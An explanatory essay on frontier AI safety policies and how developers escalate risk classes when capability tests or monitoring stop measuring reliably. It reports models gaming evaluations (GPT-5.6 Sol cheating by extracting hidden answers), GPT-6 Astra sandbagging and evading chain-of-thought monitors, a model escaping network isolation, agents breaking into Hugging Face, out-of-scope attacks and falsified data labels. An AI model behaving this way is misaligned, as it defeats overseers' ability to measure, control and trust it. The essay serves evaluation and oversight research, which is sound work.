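# Escalation rules when an AI developer loses the ability to measure a model's capabilities

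## How risk classes depend on measurement, and how measurement can be lost

A frontier AI safety policy sets out which dangerous abilities a developer of highly capable AI models will test for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, an organisation that tests such models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the twelve, counts nine that rely on capability thresholds. Under those nine, roughly, the developer tests a model, uses the results to assign it a risk class, and applies the protections that class requires, so choosing the right protections depends on the tests working.

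### From a threat to a set of safeguards

The steps are easiest to follow in how OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats cybersecurity.

OpenAI's framework starts from a threat and covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In cybersecurity, the concern is that bottlenecks such as the need for skilled labour currently limit the number of attacks, and that a model that removed them would let attackers outpace defenders.

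OpenAI derives capability thresholds from the threat. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it can automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical threshold if, given tools but no human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and execute a novel attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. In OpenAI's summary, High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical capability could open new ones.

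Evaluators then test the model on tasks that stand in for real ones, such as finding a planted flaw in a program, and try to draw out its best performance, an effort called elicitation. The developer uses the results, usually with some expert judgement, to assign the model a risk class, meaning a level in one area of risk. OpenAI names its classes after its thresholds, Microsoft has four classes from low to critical, and Anthropic has used numbered safety levels.

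The risk class determines the safeguards, meaning the security, access limits, monitoring and refusal measures a model must have. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires protection against theft of the model, measures against misuse before outsiders get access, and measures against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. At the Critical level, the 2025 text required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified sufficient safeguards.

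Caputo, Campos and colleagues argue in *Risk Tiers* (2025) that fixing the responses in advance forces a company to define which levels of risk are unacceptable and to commit to acting on them. They add the condition that the developer must measure precisely enough to put the system in a tier.

Developers sort AI models by capability, even though the underlying concern is harm, largely because they thought they could measure capability. Older industries do set limits on risk itself. US aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, and the UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) want AI companies to define such limits too, but recommend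 that they rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of the risk from an AI model are still highly unreliable. The computing power used in training is easier to measure than risk or capability, but they call it a very imperfect proxy, suitable for a first filter.

OpenAI built that expectation into its framework. A danger gets thresholds only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track it. Dangers that don't meet all five go on a second list, which is for research and has no thresholds. That list includes sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. This is a little awkward, because a model that sandbags would make the tests for every danger on the main list unreliable.

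### What a clean result is worth

When a model completes a dangerous task in a test, the developer knows the model can do at least that much. The developer learns much less from a failure, because the model may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have asked in the wrong way, supplied the wrong tools, or given up too early.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. They illustrate this with a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding (the software and tools around a model), and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. A developer with a threshold at,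 say, half the flaws would have placed the model below it after the first test and above it after the second.

Like Barnett and Thiergart, Caputo and colleagues note that capability tests give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, which they list among the tests' drawbacks. One might discount Barnett and Thiergart because they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a pessimistic part of the field, but Caputo and colleagues drew on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society.

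Whether a clean result means "shown not to be dangerous" or only "not shown to be dangerous" depends on the detection rate, which is the probability that a test or monitor reports a capability or behaviour that is really there. If a test would catch a dangerous model nine times in ten, a clean result is decent evidence of safety. If it would catch one only one time in ten, a dangerous model would pass nine times in ten, and the developer learns very little from a clean result. The detection rate can't be read from the result itself, so the developer has to establish it some other way.

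How bad this is depends on the threat. For human misuse, evaluators need to be better than the attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities, but they don't need to find the limit of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, for instance if evaluators can retrain the model for the dangerous task and nobody steals a copy, but they think current tests fall well short of it. For a model acting on its own, being better than human attackers isn't enough, because the model might use abilities that no human ever managed to elicit.

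Tests of behaviour have the same weakness as tests of ability. In September 2026 OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests, the company added a caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

A developer can base its whole safety argument on the clean result, as OpenAI did for years. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, but *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, still treats them as a goal. An inability argument is a safety case that rests on the claim that the model is not capable of causing the harm. The 2025 framework describes such an argument without using the term.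 In it, OpenAI wrote that "our models' own limitations" had until then given it confidence that the models were safe to deploy, and that it expected this to end soon. An inability argument provides no backup if the tests miss an ability, because the developer will have released the model without the safeguards that the ability called for.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine policies that set capability thresholds, but only seven of them commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities, even though thresholds depend on this. The two exceptions are Magic's and xAI's.

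### Testing before release and monitoring in use

Pre-release evaluation measures what a model can do on tasks that testers choose, while monitoring in use shows the developer what the model is doing on real work. A monitor may read the model's actions and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts. A model's monitorability is how reliably a monitor can tell from this reasoning and these actions what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

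"Before release" is also less precise than it sounds. OpenAI distinguishes research, when models train and run in sealed-off environments; internal deployment, when its employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. Models undergo a safety review between stages, and monitoring already runs during research. A model can therefore be in use, and able to do damage, long before customers have access to it.

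As models get stronger, the case for their safety depends less on evaluation and more on monitoring. For a weak model, the case rests on tests indicating that it cannot do the harm. Once a model has crossed a threshold, developers can no longer make that argument, and safety depends on safeguards. Monitoring is one of those safeguards, so a developer who can no longer monitor a High model has lost part of what the High class was supposed to guarantee.

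### Four kinds of loss

Loss of measurement means that a developer can no longer tell from its tests or monitoring whether a model is below a capability threshold or behaving as claimed. This can happen in at least four ways, which call for different remedies.

The test may be too easy to distinguish between strong models. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. In May 2026, it said its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A model that solves nearly every task has shown that its ability is at or above the level the hardest task requires. If the threshold is higher than that level, the developer cannot tell from the score whether the model has reached it.

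A test can be hard enough and still give an invalid result. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. A model might also sandbag by deliberately underperforming, or cheat by reaching the answer without using the ability the test was meant to measure. Sandbagging lowers the score and cheating usually raises it, so in both cases the score no longer reflects the ability. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra sometimes escaped detection by strategically underperforming in adversarial tests designed to evade monitoring. This is much stronger evidence of what the model can do under such pressure than of what it does unprompted.

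A developer's monitoring may no longer be sufficient, either because it does not cover every run or because the model has become harder to read. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A month later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. OpenAI also found that Astra could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions.

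Finally, a developer may have no test result at all because it suspended testing or never ran the test. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that the stop lasted 11 days and followed an incident in which a model in training got around its network isolation. The stop was a precaution, but it also cut off new test results on the models that had caused the concern. Other tests are never run because evaluators do not look for an ability that has not occurred to them.

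Some of these losses are easier to notice than others. A developer is unlikely to overlook a test it has switched off, and a row of near-perfect scores is conspicuous. Sandbagging is much harder to notice because it produces the low score the developer was hoping for. Missed detections by a monitor are also hard to notice, because the monitor raises no alert, just as when there is no problem.

### Class, safeguards and restrictions

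After losing the ability to measure a model's capabilities, a developer can raise the model's declared class, strengthen its safeguards, or tighten restrictions on who may use it for what. These are separate steps, though people often speak of them as one. The declared class is a statement about the model, while safeguards and restrictions are actions the developer can take without having settled the class.

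Precautionary classification means treating a model as if it had reached a threshold because the developer cannot rule out that it has. OpenAI did this with Astra in August 2026, in substance if not in name. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, tightened security, and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that Astra had not been classed as Critical. OpenAI gave it that designation on 1 September, with *Path to Astra*.

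Restrictions can vary a good deal within a class. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and rated it Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only a small group of vetted customers could use it, through an access tier for authorised security work. An outsider could not tell from the rating alone who those customers are or what they may do.

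A developer can decide on each of these steps at the time, or tie it to an escalation trigger, a condition fixed in advance that raises the risk class or restricts use when met. OpenAI has such a trigger for its internal monitoring. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

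Another trigger responds directly to the loss of oversight. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room, which checks whether each research job still has permission to draw output from a model. If Control Room itself goes down, the system denies every request, whatever the model's risk class.

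## Recognising that a capability test has stopped measuring

A capability test that has stopped working usually still produces a score, and the score may look ordinary. Somebody therefore has to look for the failure, whereas people at OpenAI can see when Control Room is down. Evaluators can ask, roughly from least to most effort, whether the score is near the top of the test's range, whether a different scoring method would lead to the same conclusion, whether they tried hard enough to get the model to show the ability, whether the model recognised the test, and whether the test would have detected the ability if the model had it. They can answer the first two questions with data they already have, but the last takes a separate experiment.

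### Scores near the ceiling

METR's measurements of task length show how a test stops measuring capability. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to a model's results to estimate its probability of success at each task length (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half the tasks that take an expert two hours.

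To locate the crossing, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly completes and longer ones that it mostly fails. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or longer. Estimates beyond 16 hours therefore depend on a handful of outcomes and on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape where there is almost no data. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to land in that range, for which METR gives no precise estimates. The Decoder reports that METR thinks the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones. A developer whose model is near the suite's upper limit can therefore still detect large differences in capability after losing the precision needed to determine which side of a threshold the model is on.

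Months earlier, in a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) had already reported that its error bars were historically about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for models such as Claude Opus 4.5, which were beginning to saturate the suite. Even with the historical error, if a developer set a threshold of 20 hours, a measured horizon of 11 hours could mean a true horizon anywhere from 5.5 to 22 hours. The developer also cannot use a horizon from another domain instead, since METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software and research tasks.

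Models can reach the ceiling of a test soon after it is released. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from early 2025, gives the example of Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on fixing errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. Once a benchmark is saturated, the developer needs another way to show that the model isn't dangerous, though the article points out that saturation doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

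OpenAI faced this problem with Astra and retired the two automated tests it had used for the High threshold in cybersecurity, because models had saturated them. It still had to determine whether Astra reached the Critical threshold, so it added harder benchmarks and a task with no top score. It gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to break in, while human experts watched but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a build that lacked some production protections, and after 12 more it had adapted the attack to the official release. An open-ended task like this is a good way to avoid a test's ceiling if the model succeeds, but a failure would have left the usual doubt about whether the testing had drawn out the model's full capability.

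### Conclusions that change with the scoring

In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra, cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

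METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work.

None of the three treatments is obviously right. If METR marks a cheat as a failure, it assumes in effect that Sol could not have solved the task honestly, and if it counts the cheat as a success, it assumes that Sol could have. Nobody knows which is true, because Sol cheated instead of completing an honest attempt. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this end of the scale. METR considers none of the numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6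 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

METR nonetheless concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested Sol was not far beyond the state of the art. That judgement seems reasonable, but it rests on a different kind of evidence. An evaluator could use the trend to predict the next model's capabilities before anyone had tested it, and the benchmark scores came from OpenAI itself. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of this review, and that readers shouldn't treat the exercise as formal oversight.

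A test result that depends on the scoring method is only a problem if different methods put it on different sides of the threshold. In its biology tests for Astra, OpenAI reports both a raw score and an adjusted score that counts refusals as correct answers, because it trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions and a refusal lowers the raw score just as ignorance would. On a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra's raw score was 63% and its adjusted score 90%, so the scoring method determined whether it passed the 80% threshold. On a test of troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures, both scores (48% and 63%) were above the threshold of 36%. On a third test, which uses published procedures, both (41% and 45%) were below the threshold of 54%. OpenAI used the adjusted score, which is the cautious choice.

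The wording of a test can affect its results as much as the scoring does. METR believes that the prompts and exact task instructions influence how often models cheat. In November 2026 Anthropic measured a similar effect with Siren, a test that gives its Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and leaves something useful outside. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that recent models reached or looked outside the sandbox in 21 to 32% of cases, but in about 2% or less once the instructions described the sandbox and its rules. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw the same effect with Astra. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more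 explicitly ruled it out. Such rates are therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the instructions.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), also from November, is about tests of this sort, which measure whether a model contributes to harm rather than what it can do. Anthropic writes that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". As Business Standard summarises the advice, developers should start with a clear question and separate tests that observe a model's behaviour from tests of whether an intervention changed it. They should also simulate whole conversations, and fail the model if any response is inappropriate. Anthropic warns that AI graders may favour long answers or models from the same company, and may overlook harmful content. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, it therefore wants developers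 to check such graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document the test's configuration. Most of this advice also applies to capability tests. Developers who keep those records can also rescore old results, as METR had to do with Sol.

### Whether the evaluators tried hard enough

A low score may reflect weak elicitation, as GPT-4 Turbo's did before it had better scaffolding. One quick check is to run a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI did this with Astra when testing for the Critical threshold in biology. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the version without refusals scored 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. On predicting which coronaviruses can enter which cells, they scored 0.42 and 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. Refusals probably didn't hold the model back, but poor tools or too little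 time could have.

Another check is to have a second team investigate the same question. Irregular, a security company, set Astra 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, who let Astra work for many hours with up to 64 subordinate agents, reported working attacks on a hardened operating system and a browser. The targets were different, so elicitation may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer with only Irregular's result would have had a weaker case for rating Astra Critical.

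Scores can also be too high. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known flaws in a browser component, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that the model remembered some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one, and used that instead. Its success rate was 31.5% on an internal version of the benchmark with only flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Some of the drop may come from differences in difficulty or scoring, but the 100% score was clearly not a good guide to what Astra could do with unfamiliar flaws.

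A test can stop measuring a capability when its environment gives away information about the answer. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to find the true binder (a molecule that attaches to a target protein) among five candidates without being told how many true binders there were. Some intermediate versions of the model inferred that there was exactly one, because an identifier in the test environment contained the phrase "single_true". Picking one candidate at random would then be right 20% of the time, compared with a threshold of 30%. OpenAI found the leak by reading transcripts and retired the test.

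### Whether the model recognised the test

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days and to its chain of thought for two of them. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the prompt included an explanation of the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs.

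Apollo also measured how often Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated. At xhigh, the second-highest reasoning setting Apollo reported, it did so in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo doesn't claim that Astra was faking good behaviour, but given how often the model expressed this awareness and how short the testing period was, Apollo believes the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment.

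The figures count only evaluation awareness that the model put into words, so the true rate could be higher. Researchers at OpenAI use the term metagaming for reasoning about grading or oversight that falls outside the task's scenario, and they warn that it may not stay legible in the chain of thought as training continues. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. If a model stopped mentioning tests, the measured rate would fall without the tests becoming more trustworthy.

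However, a model can notice a test and still behave as it otherwise would. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in an earlier case, GPT-5 reasoned about how it would be graded in 48% of samples, and in 14% showed that it knew its alignment was being tested. Across all the tests combined, GPT-5 showed less covert misbehaviour when it was aware of being tested. Apollo Research attributed this to differences between the test environments, but could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better under test than elsewhere. In AISI's cybersecurity exercise, Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated and sometimes attacked anyway, possibly because it thought nothing real was at stake. Awareness of a test could therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

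OpenAI tried to get round the problem by replaying real work. It had Astra and Sol each produce the next step in 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company, and counted signs of misbehaviour. Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested. This is better evidence than most artificial scenarios can provide, because the replays were hard to tell from real work. When another model was asked to pick the real record out of a pair, it chose the replay 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Astra or Sol could have recognised a test without writing it down, and the filter would not remove those cases. Astra also mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with a rate of 0.76% in the original work, which was done by a mix of models.

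In a capability test, the corresponding worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI told Astra to do this and hide it, the company's monitors mostly missed it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, also points out that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug the infrastructure for their own evaluations, which would give a misaligned model an opportunity to sabotage them.

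### What a clean result is worth

All these faults matter because they lower the detection rate, and their effect on a clean result is easy to calculate. Suppose, for illustration, that before testing, a developer sees a 20% chance that its model is above the threshold, and that the test never raises a false alarm. Of 100 such models, 20 would be above the threshold and 80 below.

With a detection rate of 90%, the test catches 18 of the 20 dangerous models and passes the other two, along with all 80 of the rest. Two of the 82 models that pass are dangerous, which is 2.4%. With a detection rate of 40%, the test passes 12 dangerous models, and 12 out of 92 is 13%. If the detection rate is zero, all 100 pass, and the probability stays at 20%, exactly where it was before anyone ran the test. In general, for a prior probability *p* and a detection rate *d*:

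probability of being above the threshold after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The developer's initial estimate of the probability that the model has the capability also matters. If that estimate is 50%, a clean test result lowers it to 9% when the test's detection rate is 90%, but only to 37.5% when the rate is 40%. How high the remaining probability must be before the developer should raise the risk class depends on how much harm would come from raising it unnecessarily and from failing to raise it when needed.

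Assuming no false alarms favours the test. If a test flags safe models at the same rate as dangerous ones, its results give the developer no evidence about whether a model is dangerous, however many dangerous models it flags.

More tests help only if they fail for different reasons. Two independent tests that each detect 40% of dangerous models would together miss 36% of them, and a model that passed both would have about an 8% probability of being dangerous. If whatever hides the ability from one test also hides it from the other, that probability stays at 13%, the same as after one test. This is a concern for any set of tests that share tools, scaffolding and a recognisable style.

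Evaluation awareness also lowers the detection rate. Suppose a test catches 90% of the dangerous models that don't recognise it and none of those that do. If half of the dangerous models recognise it, the overall detection rate is 45%, and a clean result still leaves a 12% chance that the model is dangerous. Apollo's 50.6% can't be used as the share of models that recognise the test, because it counts samples from one model, and a model that recognised the test in half its runs might still be detected in the other half.

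Developers can find the detection rate only by running the test on cases where they know the answer, such as a model that has the ability but was told to hide it. Even if the test detects every planted case, the developer needs 29 of them to claim a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Detecting ten out of ten supports a claim of only about 74% at the same confidence. A model that hides an ability on instruction may also do it differently from one that hides it unprompted.

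Passing a test is weak evidence that a problem has gone away if the developer used the same test to guide training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, commenting on Anthropic's account of testing Claude 4, describes a developer that runs the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training, uses the results to steer it towards passing, and then releases a snapshot that passes. This process guarantees a pass whether or not the underlying problem remains. OpenAI partly avoided this with Astra by building several of its behavioural tests after training had finished.

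### Signs to fix in advance

Each of these checks can become an escalation trigger if the developer writes down beforehand what result would count as a failure. Otherwise, the developer will be deciding whether the test still works when it most wants to release the model. The possible triggers below can all produce false alarms or miss a test that has stopped working.

| Trigger | How it can fire needlessly | How it can fail to fire |
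|---|---|---|
| The threshold lies beyond the range where the test has enough tasks | Other evidence already places the model clearly on one side | Faulty questions or graders keep scores below the maximum, so the test looks as if it has room left |
| Reasonable scoring methods put the model on both sides of the threshold | Someone insists on a scoring method that few experts would defend | The model cheats without anyone noticing, so all the methods agree |
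| A second team, with better tools or more time, gets a result across the threshold | The second team's tasks leaked into the training data | Both teams use much the same tools and miss the same ability |
| Verbalised evaluation awareness exceeds a fixed rate | The model mentions the test but behaves as it otherwise would | The model recognises the test without writing it down |
| The test misses more than a fixed share of planted cases | The planted cases are harder to catch than real ones would be | The planted cases are easier to catch than real ones would be |

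The awareness trigger also gives the developer a reason to train the model to stop mentioning tests. This would keep the trigger from firing even if the model still recognised tests. METR praised OpenAI for not training against Sol's chain of thought, because that would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. A developer that adopts this trigger would need to make the same commitment.

A sudden improvement in behaviour is harder to turn into a rule. METR found Sol's open cheating partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer such tendencies. Astra did show far fewer in a test that placed an off-limits target beside very hard problems, where Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting and Astra never did. OpenAI credits better training, and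 may well be right. A rule that raised the risk class whenever behaviour improved would penalise developers for succeeding, so it makes more sense for a large unexplained improvement to trigger an investigation. METR thinks such an investigation needs deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't get in an ordinary pre-release evaluation.

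## What developers' policies do when a threshold cannot be ruled out

When a developer stops trusting a test, its policy still has to specify how to assign the model a risk class in the meantime. The main question is who has the burden of proof. The developer can keep the model in the lower class until someone shows that it has crossed the threshold, or put it in the higher class until someone shows that it hasn't. This choice can determine the model's class when tests are unreliable, though it rarely matters when they work well.

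### Who has to prove what

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework mostly leaves a model in the lower class by default. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers before release. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of company leaders. If the scores stay under the indicative thresholds, SAG may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend nothing further. It can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts, but it doesn't have to. A low score can therefore be enough to keep the model in the lower class, even if a bad test produced it.

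SAG is free to be more cautious than this. OpenAI wants it to use "holistic judgment", which can include weighing how robust the tests' methods are. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision, and it requires extra protections during development for models it forecasts will reach Critical. These promises help much less when the tests reveal little about a model than when the model looks strong, because OpenAI doesn't specify how much uncertainty is too much.

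The framework sets a goal of tests with high recall, or a high detection rate, but OpenAI gives no minimum and doesn't commit to measuring recall. The framework is more specific about monitors. For example, it suggests that testers train a deliberately adversarial agent and see whether the monitors catch its harmful behaviour at a high rate. It suggests no comparable check for capability tests.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership appoints its members. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, doubts that any of these bodies would overrule the leadership. He also points out that outside evaluation happens only if OpenAI thinks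 a release warrants it, whereas the previous version promised independent audits. He says OpenAI ignored that promise, so he calls the new wording weaker but more honest.

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the next threshold to stay at its existing safety level. The case had to cover the threat, the test results, the effort put into elicitation, and a forecast of how much the results might improve before the next full round of testing. If Anthropic couldn't make that case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

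Under a rule like this, uncertainty alone can raise the class. The policy doesn't need a separate clause on broken tests, because a developer whose tests have failed can no longer make the case for the lower class. The weakness is that the developer also judges whether its own case is good enough. If it doesn't notice that a model is sandbagging, it will make a case that looks complete.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 centres on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains how much risk its models pose, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for better protections. Risk Reports can include doubts about the tests. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. But an overall judgement of risk is less automatic than the older rule, because Anthropic can report that a test has become less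 reliable and still conclude that the total risk is acceptable.

### Warning levels and safety margins

A developer can act when a model gets close to a threshold. Google DeepMind does this in its Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version dates from September 2025. The company calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets lower "alert thresholds" for its early-warning tests. A model that reaches an alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for a cybersecurity level but not the level itself, and that the company had sped up work on mitigations in response.

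The OpenAI framework has no separate warning level, and Stein-Perlman objects that it has no safety buffer either. He writes that the whole purpose of testing is to find an upper bound on a model's capabilities, but tests give a lower bound. A developer can estimate an upper bound by adding a conservative allowance to the measured result for what better elicitation or a better test would find. He also notes that the framework hardly mentions forecasting, which the previous version handled better.

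Astra's biology results show how much the size of the buffer matters. Its better score was 0.20 below the threshold on the protein-mutation test and 0.30 below on the coronavirus test, so a buffer of 0.20 would have brought only the protein-mutation score up to the threshold. A developer would also need a reason for choosing 0.20. Better scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on buffer overflows by 66 percentage points, and few developers would have allowed for a gain that large in advance.

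Stein-Perlman sees another use for a buffer. He says OpenAI has rushed evaluations to finish them before a release without delaying the release. If the company isn't going to delay, he would rather it left a buffer and did some of the testing later. This seems sensible for small updates to a model that scored far below a threshold, but it is a worse idea when the developer doubts the earlier score.

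Both buffers and alert thresholds rely on test results being roughly informative, if somewhat too low. A sandbagging model could score anywhere below its real ability, so a fixed buffer may be far too small. The model could also score low enough never to trigger the alert.

### Four models classed as a precaution

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI applied stronger protections to four models before determining whether the models had crossed the relevant thresholds.

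Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, people who used the model to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic didn't know whether that advantage would carry over to a real attempt. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out as it had for earlier models. Anthropic released Opus 4 with its level-3 protections, which included tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers to block help with such weapons. It called the step provisional and ruled out the need for level 4.

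ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT from July 2025, could browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards for High, which included monitoring biology-related conversations and acting against accounts that misused the system. In June, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it had already set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and work with outside experts.

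In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that OpenAI was already assuming new models could reach the High level in cybersecurity. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first that OpenAI treated as High in that area. OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. The company added safeguards against misuse and a way for vetted security professionals to get fuller access. By August, OpenAI was using firmer wording, describing GPT-5.6 Sol as a model it had "assessed" at High.

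The developers gave up fairly little by taking the precaution in these three cases, because they had the safeguards ready and could release the models with them. The cases are therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if the higher class meant not releasing a model at all.

**GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026.** OpenAI was less ready for models at the Critical level. In 2025 it wrote that it had no such models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The framework listed no safeguards for Critical and only told OpenAI to halt development until it had specified some. Stein-Perlman pointed out at the time that OpenAI hadn't worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

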